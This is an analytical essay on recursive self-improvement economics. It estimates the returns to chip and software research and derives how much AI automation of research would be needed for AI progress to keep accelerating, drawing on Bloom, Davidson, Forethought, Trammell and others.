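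The estimate of returns could also be too low, because the records may miss more research in the early years than in the later ones. Effort would then have grown more slowly than the series shows. Bloom and colleagues included defunct firms to limit this problem, but they acknowledge that it could remain.

### Transistors, FLOP per dollar and useful work

A takeoff model needs r for FLOP per dollar, for which transistor counts are an imperfect substitute. A processor can have more transistors because it is larger and costs more, and a better design can do more arithmetic with the same number of transistors.

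The value of r depends on how progress is measured, even for the same change in technology. Halving a transistor's width cuts its area to a quarter, so density doubles twice, and an r of 5 for density is an r of 2.5 for width. Both values are equally correct, but the feedback loop depends on FLOP per dollar. Comparing the 5 for chips with the 0.32 for the economy also calls for some caution, because the first describes a component and the second describes overall efficiency.

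Dividing *GATE*'s initial 27.5% growth in FLOP per dollar by the 6.8% growth in research effort gives an r of about 4. This calculation mixes a recent growth rate with a long average, so it only checks the order of magnitude. Davidson's estimate of about 5.2 is better matched because it comes from data on graphics processors.

A lower figure comes from the productivity of the chip industry. In the appendix, Bloom and colleagues compare research effort with total factor productivity in US semiconductor manufacturing from 1975 to 2011, which is closer to value for money than a transistor count is. They assume that research takes five years to affect production. With either of the alternative wage adjustments, β is about 0.3, so r is about 3.3. If the price of chip-making equipment does not reflect all of its benefits, research by equipment makers shows up as higher productivity at the chip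 makers, so they ran the calculation both with and without equipment research.

FLOP per dollar can in turn overstate what a chip does for AI. To write text, a processor must repeatedly fetch from memory the numbers that make up the AI model, and large models run on many processors that have to exchange results. Suppose a processor spends half its time on arithmetic and half waiting for data. Doubling the speed of arithmetic cuts the total time by a quarter, so the chip does only a third more work in the same time. Chip research can also reduce the waiting, through faster memory and better links between chips, but FLOP per dollar counts only arithmetic and so misses both the waiting and these improvements.

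Processors can also do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and AI developers have learned to use 8 bits or even 4 where they once used 16 or 32. The gain is real, but it can't continue for long because there are few bits left to remove. A growth rate from a period that included several of these reductions is therefore a poor guide to the next decade.

The long average may also hide a change in pace. Bloom and colleagues mention both claims that Moore's Law is slowing and a shift in chip design from speed towards saving energy. A slowdown would strengthen their argument, since it would mean that even more research was producing less progress, but it would lower r. With research effort growing at 6.8% a year, each fall of five percentage points in the growth of chip quality lowers r by about 0.7.

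However, data from only a few recent years could give a misleadingly low value. If research spending jumps and new technology takes five years to reach the market, the calculation includes the extra spending well before the resulting improvement. The models also define hardware quality as FLOP per dollar, which depends on what buyers pay. If a chip designer with few competitors keeps part of an improvement as profit, hardware quality by this measure rises more slowly than the technology behind it.

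### What two growth rates can reveal

Erdil and colleagues call dividing one growth rate by another the "naive" method, and rate its accuracy as "rough estimates". It works when both series grow exponentially, as Moore's Law and chip research roughly did. But series this smooth contain little information, because anything else that grew steadily after 1971 would fit equally well, including the number of chips that factories had produced and learned from.

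A more demanding test would be to check whether years of unusually fast growth in research led to unusually fast progress. Erdil and colleagues describe statistical methods for this, but warn that in many fields no measure of research input predicts progress significantly better than a model that omits research. This reflects the limits of the data and doesn't prove that research is useless, but it does mean that the estimate of 5 relies on a reasonable prior belief that research made chips better.

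The method also cannot separate λ from β. Bloom and colleagues repeated their analysis with λ at 0.75 instead of 1. Research productivity then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which puts β at about 0.15 and leaves the ratio of λ to β at about 5. *GATE*'s conversion starts from a λ of 0.4 and a β of about 0.08, also a ratio of about 5.

These pairs of values fit the past equally well but give different predictions. The table shows what would happen if AI did all chip research and each doubling of hardware quality doubled the research input.

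| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Doublings until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 5.2 | 57% | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 66% | 5 to 6 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 5.2 | 80% | 10 |

Evidence on λ from other sources is inconclusive. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at any one time, which points to a λ well below 1. Bloom and colleagues see no consensus and note an argument that λ could exceed 1 if researchers benefit from having more colleagues.

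### Would AI researchers get the same returns?

The historical estimate comes from a period when the effective number of human researchers doubled about once a decade. AI could multiply research effort much faster, and Bloom and colleagues give a reason to expect lower returns if it does. They distinguish a short-run λ from a long-run one. If research doubled within a year, much of the new work could duplicate existing work, whereas a gradual increase gives people time to spread out into new problems. Halving λ while leaving β at 0.19 would lower r from 5.2 to about 2.6.

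AI systems doing chip research could also duplicate each other's work more than people do. Copies of one system share the same training, so they may try the same approach to a problem where human engineers from different firms would try several. On the other hand, a human field that expands quickly has to hire less able people, which is one common cause of a low λ. That cause wouldn't apply to AI, because the millionth copy of a system is as able as the first.

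AI might also weaken one source of diminishing returns over time. Bloom and colleagues cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now are older when they first patent and work in larger teams. As a field advances, newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. An AI system has to learn this material only once, and then every copy has it. The part of β that comes from having more to learn would then be smaller for AI than for people, though the part that comes from having already used the easy ideas would be the same.

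It is hard to say which of these effects would be stronger, because no period in the historical data combines fast growth in effort with researchers who can be copied. Over a short takeoff, duplication seems the larger concern because it applies from the first month, while the savings on training matter more as the field advances.

### A defensible range

For past growth in total research effort, r was probably between 3 and 7, although the returns to AI labour alone would be lower. Industry productivity gives a value near the bottom of that range, and the patent-weighted budgets give one slightly above the top. FLOP per dollar gives 4 and the baseline transistor count gives 5, so a central value of 4 to 5 is reasonable. For a sudden increase in effort, the range should extend down to about 2, because more duplication could halve the returns. Davidson's 5.2 therefore fits past growth but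 is somewhat optimistic for a model of fast automation.

Values of r near 1 are harder to reach. Reducing 3.3 by a quarter for research in other fields and then halving λ gives about 1.2, but this requires every adjustment to lower r. For transistor counts to give an r of 1 directly, research effort would have had to grow as fast as the counts did, about three-million-fold since 1971. Even Intel's own research, which started from almost nothing, grew only 347-fold.

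## Could automated chip research alone keep AI progress accelerating?

Chips have kept up their pace of improvement for decades only because firms kept adding researchers. A self-sustaining feedback loop would have to accelerate without such additions from outside. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as a rise in a technology's percentage growth rate as the technology improves, while all outside inputs stay fixed. Applying this definition to chips means holding fixed everything else that drives AI progress.

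### The loop by itself

Suppose AI software stops improving and the world spends the same amount on chips every year. Data centres still replace old chips with better ones, so computing capacity keeps growing. A constant fraction of that capacity runs AI systems that work on chip research. These systems do a fixed share of the research tasks, f_H, and a constant number of people do the rest.

With software and spending fixed, the amount of AI labour depends only on hardware quality. Once data centres have replaced their old chips, a doubling of H doubles the computation and so the number of AI researchers:

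AI labour ∝ H

The next step combines AI labour with human labour, weighting each by its share of the tasks:

E ∝ (AI labour)^f_H × (human labour)^(1−f_H)

If AI does 30% of the tasks, doubling AI labour raises total research input by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. This form assumes that plentiful AI can partly make up for scarce people, which may be too generous. Human labour is constant here, so it drops out:

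E ∝ H^f_H

In the idea production function, the growth rate of H is proportional to E^λ × H^(−β). Substituting for E gives

growth rate of H ∝ H^(f_H·λ) × H^(−β) = H^(f_H·λ − β)

The first factor comes from the additional AI researchers, and the second from the growing difficulty of the research. Growth speeds up if f_H·λ is greater than β. Dividing both by β turns this into a condition on the returns to research:

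f_H × r > 1

When AI does all the research, this condition is the usual one, that r exceeds 1. If it does only part, r has to be higher, because better chips multiply only that part of the research input.

Cunningham and colleagues derive conditions like this by adding up the effects of a technology's level on its own absolute progress and requiring the total to exceed 1. Chips have two such effects. The direct one contributes 1 − β, or about 0.8 if β is 0.2, and the one through AI researchers contributes f_H·λ. Because the direct effect alone is only about 0.2 short of 1, a fairly small amount of automation could bring the total above 1.

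### Worked cases

The table applies the formula to two pairs of values that fit the history of chips about equally well, and both pairs give an r of 5.

| λ | β | Share of research done by AI (f_H) | Exponent (f_H·λ − β) | Effect of each doubling of H on its growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.8 | Multiplies it by 1.74 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0.2 | 10% | −0.1 | Multiplies it by 0.93 |
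| 0.4 | 0.08 | 100% | 0.32 | Multiplies it by 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 20% | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 10% | −0.04 | Multiplies it by 0.97 |

Suppose H takes three years to double at first, which is roughly its recent pace. If λ is 1 and AI does all the research, the next three doublings take about 1.7, 1.0 and 0.6 years, so chips become 16 times as good in a little over six years. At 20% automation, every doubling takes three years, so the same improvement takes 12 years, and at 10% it takes a little over 13 years.

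An AI that falls short of the threshold can still make chips better than they would have been without it. In the 10% case, progress slows down, but less than it would without AI. With a fixed research staff and no automation, each doubling of H would cut the growth rate by 13%. With 10% automation, the cut is 7%.

Lowering λ to 0.4 and β to 0.08 leaves the threshold at 20%, because it depends only on their ratio. But above the threshold, progress accelerates much more gradually. Under full automation, the second, third and fourth doublings take about 2.4, 1.9 and 1.5 years, so a 16-fold improvement takes nearly nine years instead of six.

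In both cases the automated share stays constant, which probably understates the loop's strength. Better chips make larger training runs affordable even if software is frozen, and a more capable AI could take over more tasks. A loop that starts at 10% automation might therefore slow for a few years, pass 20% and then accelerate. How soon that happened would depend on how much more training compute each new task required.

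### The 20% threshold

In the worked cases, chip research alone keeps AI progress accelerating once AI automates more than 20% of it. In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, 5% automation outside software research is enough, but AI also does all the software research.

The 20% threshold is 1/r with r equal to 5, so it is as uncertain as r. The threshold is 14% if r is 7, 30% if r is 3.3, the value that the chip industry's productivity suggests, and 50% if r is 2, which is possible if a sudden increase in research effort leads to a lot of duplicated work. None of these thresholds requires full automation, but an AI that does a seventh of chip research is very different in practice from one that does half.

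The percentage also refers to tasks weighted by their contribution to research, not to the number of tasks or the hours people spend on them. An AI that drafts every report at a chip firm has automated very little of the firm's research if those reports do little to improve chips.

### Forethought's odds

In a rough Forethought research note, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work and ask how likely progress is to accelerate afterwards.

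| Work that AI has fully automated | Chance that progress accelerates |
|---|---|
| Software research alone | About 50% |
| Chip research alone | About 65% |
| Chip production alone | About 80% |
| Software and chip research | About 75% |
| All three | About 90% |

For chip research, Forethought starts from the historical r of about 5, which counts all spending on hardware research. It assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of the research input, which lowers r to 3. It then doubles r to 6, on the grounds that better chips can run more copies of an AI and also allow a larger training run, which produces a more capable AI. Davidson had estimated that doubling the size of a training run leads to one to two doublings of the work an AI does per operation, and Forethought assumes one.

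Forethought then lowers r to about 4, because researchers will already have found more of the easy improvements by the time AI takes over the research. It lowers r again, without giving a number, in deference to experts who believe the current way of making chips is nearing its fundamental limits. It still considers r likely to be "comfortably above 1".

The doubling for capability is the most important adjustment and the easiest to question. In the derivation above, it makes AI labour proportional to H² instead of H, which would halve the automation threshold to 10%. The doubling is plausible if developers have enough training data to use the additional computation, and if a more capable AI is better at chip research. Without it, the other adjustments give a final value of 2 instead of 4.

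The one-third reduction for harder discoveries has some support in the data. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimated an r of 7.1 for 1970–2008 and 4.3 for 2008–2018, a similar proportional drop. But the later period is short, and Davidson's estimate for graphics processors in 2006–2022 is higher, at 5.2.

Forethought does not discount for duplicated work, which could halve the returns if research effort rose suddenly. Including that discount would lower its central estimate of r from 4 to 2, or to 1 if the doubling for capability were also removed. Odds of 65% are therefore reasonable, even with a central estimate of 4.

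Forethought gives a 75% chance that the software and chip research loops together could sustain acceleration. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could do so alone would be about 83%, and the chance for the two together should be at least as high, since two loops that are too weak separately might succeed in combination. Forethought's estimate is lower because the loops could fail for the same reason. For example, if research depends mostly on things other than intelligence, software and chip research would both benefit little from smarter AI. If extra computation fails to make AI more intelligent, both loops that run through chips would be weaker.

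All of these figures concern what is technologically possible. Forethought sets aside human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, and says the overall chance of acceleration is lower. These obstacles matter especially for chip research because the supply chain runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A war or trade dispute involving any of them could interrupt the loop, even if AI could do every engineer's job. A software loop inside one American company would be less exposed.

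### Laboratories and test equipment

Even an AI that did all the thinking in chip research would need somewhere to test its ideas. Let *a* be the share of research input that consists of thinking, with laboratories, test equipment and materials making up the rest. If AI does all the thinking and the supply of equipment stays fixed, research input becomes

E ∝ (AI labour)^a × (equipment)^(1−a) ∝ H^a

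This is the earlier equation with *a* in place of f_H, so fully automating thinking has the same effect as partly automating research. If thinking is 60% of the input, as Forethought assumes, the equivalent f_H is 0.6. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, each doubling of H multiplies H's growth rate by 1.32 instead of 1.74.

Acceleration stops when the share of thinking falls to 1/r. The table shows this threshold for several values of r, and the fraction of the thinking that AI would have to do if equipment made up 40% of research input.

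| r for all research input | Equipment share at which acceleration stops | Share of thinking AI must automate if equipment is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 33% |
| 3.3 | 70% | 51% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 1.2 | 17% | Full automation is not enough |

At the historical r of 5, equipment would stop the loop from accelerating only if it made up at least four-fifths of research input. If r is 2 and equipment's share is 40%, AI would have to do five-sixths of the thinking for the loop to accelerate, including work that chip engineers learn slowly from senior colleagues. If r is 1.2, the lowest value the historical evidence can reasonably support, the same equipment share would prevent acceleration even if AI did all the thinking.

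As the table also shows, the 20% threshold is easy to misread because it applies to all research input, including equipment. If thinking is 60% of that input, AI has to do a third of the thinking to reach the threshold.

The 60% figure is an assumption, and the true share probably differs a lot between firms. A processor designer can test much of its work in simulation, but a firm developing a new way to print circuits has to build machines and run silicon through them. The loop could therefore be strong for design and weak for manufacturing processes, even if the industry average were well above the threshold.

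Chip firms also spend part of their research budgets on computers, which would improve along with the chips. Counting less of the equipment as fixed for this reason would not change the threshold, as long as computing kept the same share of research input. The historical estimate of r already includes the benefit of cheaper computing to past researchers, so treating computation as a separate input would add a route for feedback but also raise β by the same amount.

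### More researchers than research can use

The derivation treats λ as constant, so a thousandfold increase in AI researchers speeds up progress by the same factor whether it starts from a hundred researchers or a hundred million. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over, and some of those steps can't start until others are finished.

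Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at once. The ceiling rises with "parallelization technology", meaning tools for dividing up research, doing the parts at the same time and combining the results. Examples include an accurate simulator of a production line, which lets engineers test many changes in parallel, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

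The effect on the chip loop depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose, for illustration, that AI does all chip research and the ceiling, the number of AI researchers the field can use, grows in proportion to H^p. If p is at least 1, the ceiling keeps up with the supply of researchers and doesn't affect the loop. If p is lower, the exponent in the growth formula becomes p·λ − β, so the loop accelerates more slowly. When p equals 1/r, growth is steady. With an r of 5, the ceiling would have to rise by more than 15% for each doubling of hardware quality to keep the loop accelerating.

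There is almost no evidence on whether that can be achieved, though it sounds easy. Trammell thinks a lack of researchers has usually held technology back more than a lack of ways to use them. If so, past progress happened below the ceiling, and we can't use it to tell how quickly the ceiling moves. A high historical r is still necessary for acceleration in this model, but no longer sufficient.

AI researchers can share code, experimental results and everything a colleague has read, without years of training. Trammell expects this could bring a large one-time jump, compared with human researchers, in how many can work together, and still considers a technological explosion the probable result of automating research. However, a one-time jump makes progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

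### Acceleration and speed

Forethought distinguishes the initial speed-up, when AI takes over the research, from any acceleration that follows. Progress could become ten times as fast overnight and then stay at that pace, or it could start at today's pace and accelerate for decades. The condition f_H × r > 1 concerns only the later acceleration.

Chips now contribute a small part of AI progress. Forethought cites an estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. Chips that double in quality every three years provide growth of 26% a year, which is a tenth as much when measured in orders of magnitude. If software froze and spending stayed flat, AI progress would at first slow down by a factor of about ten. Hardware quality would have to improve ten times as fast as it does now to restore the recent pace.

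The next table shows how long that would take if AI did all the thinking in chip research, with an r of 5 in every row. The second-to-last column assumes no initial speed-up, and the last assumes that AI immediately does ten times as much thinking as human researchers did.

| Case | Improvement in H needed, starting from the current pace | Years needed, starting from the current pace | Years needed after a tenfold jump in thinking |
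|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, no fixed equipment | 18-fold | 6 | 0 |
| λ = 1, equipment 40% of input | 320-fold | 11 | 2 |
| λ = 0.4, no fixed equipment | 1,300-fold | 14 | 4 to 5 |
| λ = 0.4, equipment 40% of input | 1.8 million-fold | 26 | 14 |

All four loops accelerate, but without the initial tenfold jump in thinking, they take 6 to 26 years to restore the recent pace of AI progress. The slowest might never do so, because it requires slightly more than the roughly six orders of magnitude by which Forethought thinks chips could improve before reaching physical limits. The jump shortens this time in every case, but it helps least where λ is low and equipment is scarce.

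Davidson's forecast for human research includes a similar delay. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guesses that once investors recognise AI's economic potential, spending on hardware research might grow by 17% a year instead of about 5%. With an r of 5.2, hardware quality would eventually double about every nine months. But the level of a technology depends on all the research done so far, and a few years of faster spending add little to decades of earlier work. Davidson calculated that chips would take more than ten years to reach the new rate of improvement. A sudden jump in effort would shorten the lag, and AI could provide that jump if there were enough chips to run it.

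Acceleration can also end long before progress does. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a loop that accelerates today may later stop accelerating, because the strength of each link can change. If thinking makes up 60% of research input, the chip loop stops accelerating when r falls to about 1.7. Chips would still be improving quickly at that point, possibly much faster than they ever did under human researchers, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

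The loop slows further because old chips stay in use. AI runs on all the chips in use, whereas the derivation assumes that AI labour keeps up with the quality of the newest ones. Suppose data centres lose 30% of their capacity each year, as in *GATE*. When new chips improve ten times as fast as they do now, most of the stock is far behind the newest designs, and the stock can run only about a fifth as many AI researchers as the formula assumes. This lag does not move the threshold, because the gap between old and new chips stays constant when growth is steady, but it weakens the acceleration above the threshold. With full automation, a λ of 1 and no fixed equipment, each doubling of H eventually multiplies the growth rate by about 1.3 instead of 1.74.

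## How do better chips and better software speed each other up?

Better software would provide extra AI researchers, which the chip loop alone leaves out. In their 2026 model, Davidson and colleagues find that software and chip research can together make growth hyperbolic even if each field's loop would fizzle out on its own.

### Two fields that help each other

Let S be the efficiency of AI software and H be hardware quality, as before. Each field has its own diminishing returns, β_S and β_H, and each now gets help from the other:

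growth rate of S ∝ S^(−β_S) × H^(φ_S)

growth rate of H ∝ H^(−β_H) × S^(φ_H)

The spillover exponent φ_S (phi) measures how strongly better chips speed up software research, and φ_H measures how strongly better software speeds up chip research. If φ_S is 0.5, doubling hardware quality makes software research 41% faster.

When software doubles, the next improvement becomes harder to find. Software keeps growing at the same rate only if chips have gone through β_S/φ_S doublings in the meantime. Likewise, each doubling of chips calls for β_H/φ_H doublings of software. Both fields can speed up if these two ratios multiply to less than 1, which is the same as

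β_S × β_H < φ_S × φ_H

When both β values are 0.5 and both φ values are 0.6, each doubling in one field requires only 0.83 of a doubling in the other. Growth therefore speeds up in both fields, although it would slow down in either one if the other stopped improving.

The condition can hold only if better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research. If better chips do nothing for software research, φ_S is zero and the condition fails, however large φ_H is.

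Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) extend this test to more sectors in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, an earlier presentation of the model. They put the exponents into a matrix with a row and a column for each sector. Growth is hyperbolic if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly all the links together amplify a change, is above 1.

### How automation creates the spillovers

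If people do all the research, both φ terms are zero in this model, because a more efficient AI algorithm does not produce any more chip engineers. Automation changes this. With a fixed number of chips, the amount of AI labour is proportional to S × H. If AI does a share f_S of the tasks in software research and f_H of those in chip research, and the number of human researchers stays constant, the research inputs are

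E_S ∝ (S × H)^f_S

E_H ∝ (S × H)^f_H

Setting λ to 1 and putting these into the idea production functions gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(f_S − β_S) × H^(f_S)

growth rate of H ∝ H^(f_H − β_H) × S^(f_H)

Compared with the first pair of equations, automation has reduced each β to β − f and raised each φ from zero to f. AI researchers partly offset the diminishing returns in their own field, and they also pass on progress from the other field. The condition becomes

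(β_S − f_S) × (β_H − f_H) < f_S × f_H

Multiplying out the left side produces an f_S × f_H that cancels the one on the right. Dividing what remains by β_S × β_H leaves

f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H > 1

If λ is not 1, each 1/β becomes λ/β, which is r, so the general condition is f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H > 1. The strengths of the two loops are added together. With no automation in software research, the condition reduces to the one for chips alone.

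Suppose AI does half of software research and 12% of chip research, with r_S at 1 and r_H at 5. The software loop then has a strength of 0.5 and the chip loop 0.6. Each is below 1, but their sum is 1.1, so the two together eventually accelerate.

Better chips and better software may take a long time to speed each other up. Suppose software starts out improving sixfold a year and chips by 26% a year, roughly their recent rates, and that the number of human researchers, the budgets and AI's share of the work stay fixed. At first, chips improve too slowly to offset the diminishing returns in software. The equations for this case show software progress falling to about 1.5-fold a year over some 13 years, while chip progress rises to nearly 50% a year. Both accelerate only after that, and their pace takes nearly 40 more years to double. AI progress could therefore be slower than today's for decades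 even if the sum is slightly above 1.

### Adding the rest of the economy

So far the number of chips has been fixed. If AI also does some of the economy's other work, output rises, and part of the extra output buys more chips to run more AI. With this economic loop, the condition for hyperbolic growth is

f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

f_Y is AI's share of the tasks in producing goods and services, f_A is its share of the tasks in research outside software and chips, and α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, about 0.4. Each term is the number of further doublings, whole or fractional, that one doubling of AI labour causes through one route. If the terms add up to more than 1, each doubling leads to more than one further doubling.

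| Term | Work that AI takes over | How this adds AI labour | Size of the term at full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_Y | Producing goods and services | Higher output buys more chips | 1 |
| f_S·r_S | Software research | Each chip runs more AI | About 1 |
| f_H·r_H | Chip research | Each dollar of chips buys more computation | 5 |
| f_A·r_A/(1−α) | Research in the rest of the economy | Higher productivity raises output, which buys more chips | 0.53 |

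The value for goods and services is 1, even though labour earns only about 60% of income, because some of the extra output becomes new machines and buildings, which raise output again. If AI does 10% of production tasks, doubling AI labour directly raises output by 0.06 of a doubling, and this investment brings the total gain to 0.06/0.6, or 0.1 of a doubling. The last term, where r_A is 0.32, is divided by 1 − α for the same reason. To get a formula this simple, Davidson and colleagues assume that capital wears out completely each period, so that the stocks of machines and chips always keep up with investment.

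The economic loop is probably slower than the software loop, as Cunningham and colleagues also expect. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The loop looks much stronger if output is measured as an AI firm's revenue rather than the output of the whole economy, because that revenue has roughly tripled each year. However, outside investors fund most of AI developers' spending, so chip purchases can far exceed AI's contribution to output, and can fall if investors lose confidence.

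### How much automation is enough?

If AI does the same share of the work in every sector covered by the condition, the threshold is 1 divided by the sum of the sizes in the table. For example, the 17% for software and chips is 1/(1 + 5). The last column below shows the result with r_H set to 2, a cautious value for a sudden rise in research effort.

| Where AI does the work | Share needed if r_H is 5 | Share needed if r_H is 2 |
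|---|---|---|
| Software research alone | About 100% | About 100% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 33% |
| Every sector except chip research | 40% | 40% |
| Every sector | 13% | 22% |

The threshold for the whole economy is low mostly because of chip research. If AI did no chip research, it would have to do 40% of the work everywhere else. Including chip research lowers that share to 13%, or to 22% with the lower returns.

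Automating one percentage point of chip research has the same effect as automating five points of software research, because the returns to chip research are five times as high. If AI does 1% of the tasks in each field, doubling AI labour increases the research input in both by 0.01 of a doubling. This improves software efficiency by 0.01 of a doubling and hardware quality by 0.05. AI labour is proportional to the product of the two, so the same percentage improvement in either increases it equally. The comparison is between shares of each field's work, so it doesn't imply that one automated chip engineer contributes as much as five automated programmers. It also ignores the fact that better chips take longer to arrive than better software.

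*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a chip-research task has about ten times the impact of automating a task in producing final goods. The condition gives a ratio of five for that comparison. The ratio between chip research and research in the rest of the economy is 5/0.53, or about 9, which is closer to the column's figure.

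Automation can speed up growth a lot before it reaches the threshold where growth turns hyperbolic. If each doubling of AI labour returns half a doubling, that half returns a quarter, the quarter an eighth, and so on, which roughly doubles growth. If each doubling returns nine-tenths of a doubling, growth becomes almost ten times as fast. Davidson and colleagues estimate that automating 8% of tasks in every sector would double the growth of output, though the rounded values used here put it closer to 7%. It might be hard to tell from growth figures alone which side of the threshold the economy was on.

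In the 2025 presentation, Davidson and colleagues ask why automating agriculture was not enough to cause a growth explosion. One of their answers is that diminishing returns are weaker in chips and software than in agriculture. Another is that farm machinery may have contributed to a growth explosion that is still under way.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the 13% threshold relies on a generous assumption about how well abundant AI can make up for scarce human labour.

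### How soon could growth become hyperbolic?

Davidson and colleagues also ran simulations to estimate how long the process might take. In each run, AI's share of the work jumps to a new level at the start and stays there. The third column below applies the condition to each run, using the rounded values above.

| AI's share of software research | AI's share everywhere else | Sum of the terms | Years until the singularity date |
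|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1.33 | About 6 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.13 | 16 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.51 | 9 |
| 15% | 15% | 1.13 | 16 |

The singularity date is when the equations reach infinity. Ord shows that they could not do so if each round of the loop took a fixed amount of time. The date is best understood as a rough indication of when growth would become too fast for the model to describe.

Chip research makes a large difference even at 5% automation. It contributes 0.25 to the sum in the first two runs, compared with less than 0.08 from the rest of the economy. Without it, the run with 80% software automation would have a sum of 0.88 and would never become hyperbolic. The run with full software automation would still become hyperbolic, but its sum would be only 1.08.

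A higher sum doesn't always bring an earlier date. The run with 20% automation everywhere has the highest sum but takes three years longer than the run with full software automation. This is probably because the sum describes the long-run balance between feedback and diminishing returns, while the date also depends on how strongly research responds right away. With λ at 1, doubling AI labour doubles the speed of software research under full automation, but raises it by only 15% under 20% automation.

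The sudden jump in automation is the least realistic feature of these runs. In practice AI would take over research gradually, which would delay the start. It would also probably keep taking over more tasks, which the fixed shares don't allow, so the runs could be biased in either direction. Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation's investment rates as unrealistic. These rates matter a great deal for chips, because a new design adds no AI labour until someone buys the hardware. A run in the paper's appendix is slower than the main one, and the 2025 presentation lists construction time and the extra cost of expanding quickly among the model's omissions.

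The six-year figure is therefore better read as an illustration of how fast the feedback could work than as a forecast. It also depends on r, the returns to software research. Davidson and colleagues cite an r of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other software, and use 1 in the condition. With 0.825 instead, full software automation and 5% automation elsewhere would give a sum of 1.15. This is close to the sums in the two runs that take 16 years, so the process would probably take much longer than six years.

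### How high are the returns to software research?

The software loop has been harder to measure than the chip loop, even though its records are more recent. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, compared growth in the number of published papers, their measure of research input, with how quickly the computation needed for a given result fell. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that this comparison gave an r of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

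Paper counts miss a lot of relevant research. For example, many language models use "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network. That idea owes much to work in computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed it. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI's computing budget and staff from 2022 to 2025. In continuously compounded terms, computing grew by 130% a year and staff by 85%. They assumed computing made up about two-thirds of research costs, which gives a weighted average of 115%. Software efficiency grew by about 110%, and dividing that by 115% gives an r of 0.96.

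This measure is also incomplete, because OpenAI uses ideas from universities and other firms. Academic staff and computing have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth in research input and raise r.

Tadepalli estimates how fast the cost of running AI at a given level of performance is falling. This is closer to the quantity that matters for the feedback loop, since running costs determine how many AI researchers a stock of chips can support. He combines four estimates to get an efficiency gain of about 2.5-fold a year, and uses a growth rate of about 2.4-fold a year for staff at AI developers. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.07.

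The next table shows what each estimate would mean for automation, with r_H at 5.

| Basis of the estimate | r_S | Range | Threshold for software alone | Threshold for software and chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Out of reach | 17% |
| OpenAI's computing and staff | 0.96 | Not given | Out of reach | 17% |
| Running costs and staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% | 16% |
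| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% | 16% |
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% | 15% |

Whether software could keep accelerating by itself depends almost entirely on which of these estimates is right. If the values from paper counts are right, AI would need to do about half to four-fifths of software research instead of all of it. The share of research AI would need to do for software and chips together barely changes, because chips contribute most of the sum. For all sectors combined, it would fall from 13% to no lower than 12%.

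Newer measurements of software progress suggest higher returns. Epoch AI argues that some earlier analyses used rates of progress that were too low. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, the calculation based on OpenAI's inputs gives an r of about 1.6 instead of 0.96. But the 1.6 figure combines data from different periods, and part of the faster progress may come from better training data, which AI researchers might find harder to supply.

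### What chips add to an uncertain software loop

In Tadepalli's model, a single value of r cannot capture whether software progress keeps accelerating, because AI must both become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and keep taking over tasks that only people can do. The returns for both must be above 1, and Tadepalli estimates them at 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for new tasks. To allow for uncertainty in the data, he draws 200,000 sets of values at random. Both returns are above 1 in 49% of the draws, and only the return for efficiency falls short in another 37%.

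Better chips could make up for that shortfall. Tadepalli holds the amount of computation fixed, reasoning that it is unlikely to be part of the loop over a short period. Over a longer period, better chips would add AI labour, as more efficient software does. If the returns to software efficiency were 0.45, the bottom of Tadepalli's range, and AI eventually did nearly all software research, it would need to do 11% of chip research to make up the shortfall. With r_H at 2, it would need to do 28%. Better chips would help less in the 7% of draws where the only problem is that AI takes over new tasks too slowly, because the people doing the remaining tasks would still hold back the research.

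Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how strong the software loop is today. They take r to be about 1, since software efficiency and research input have both been tripling each year. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived, though it seems to be rising.

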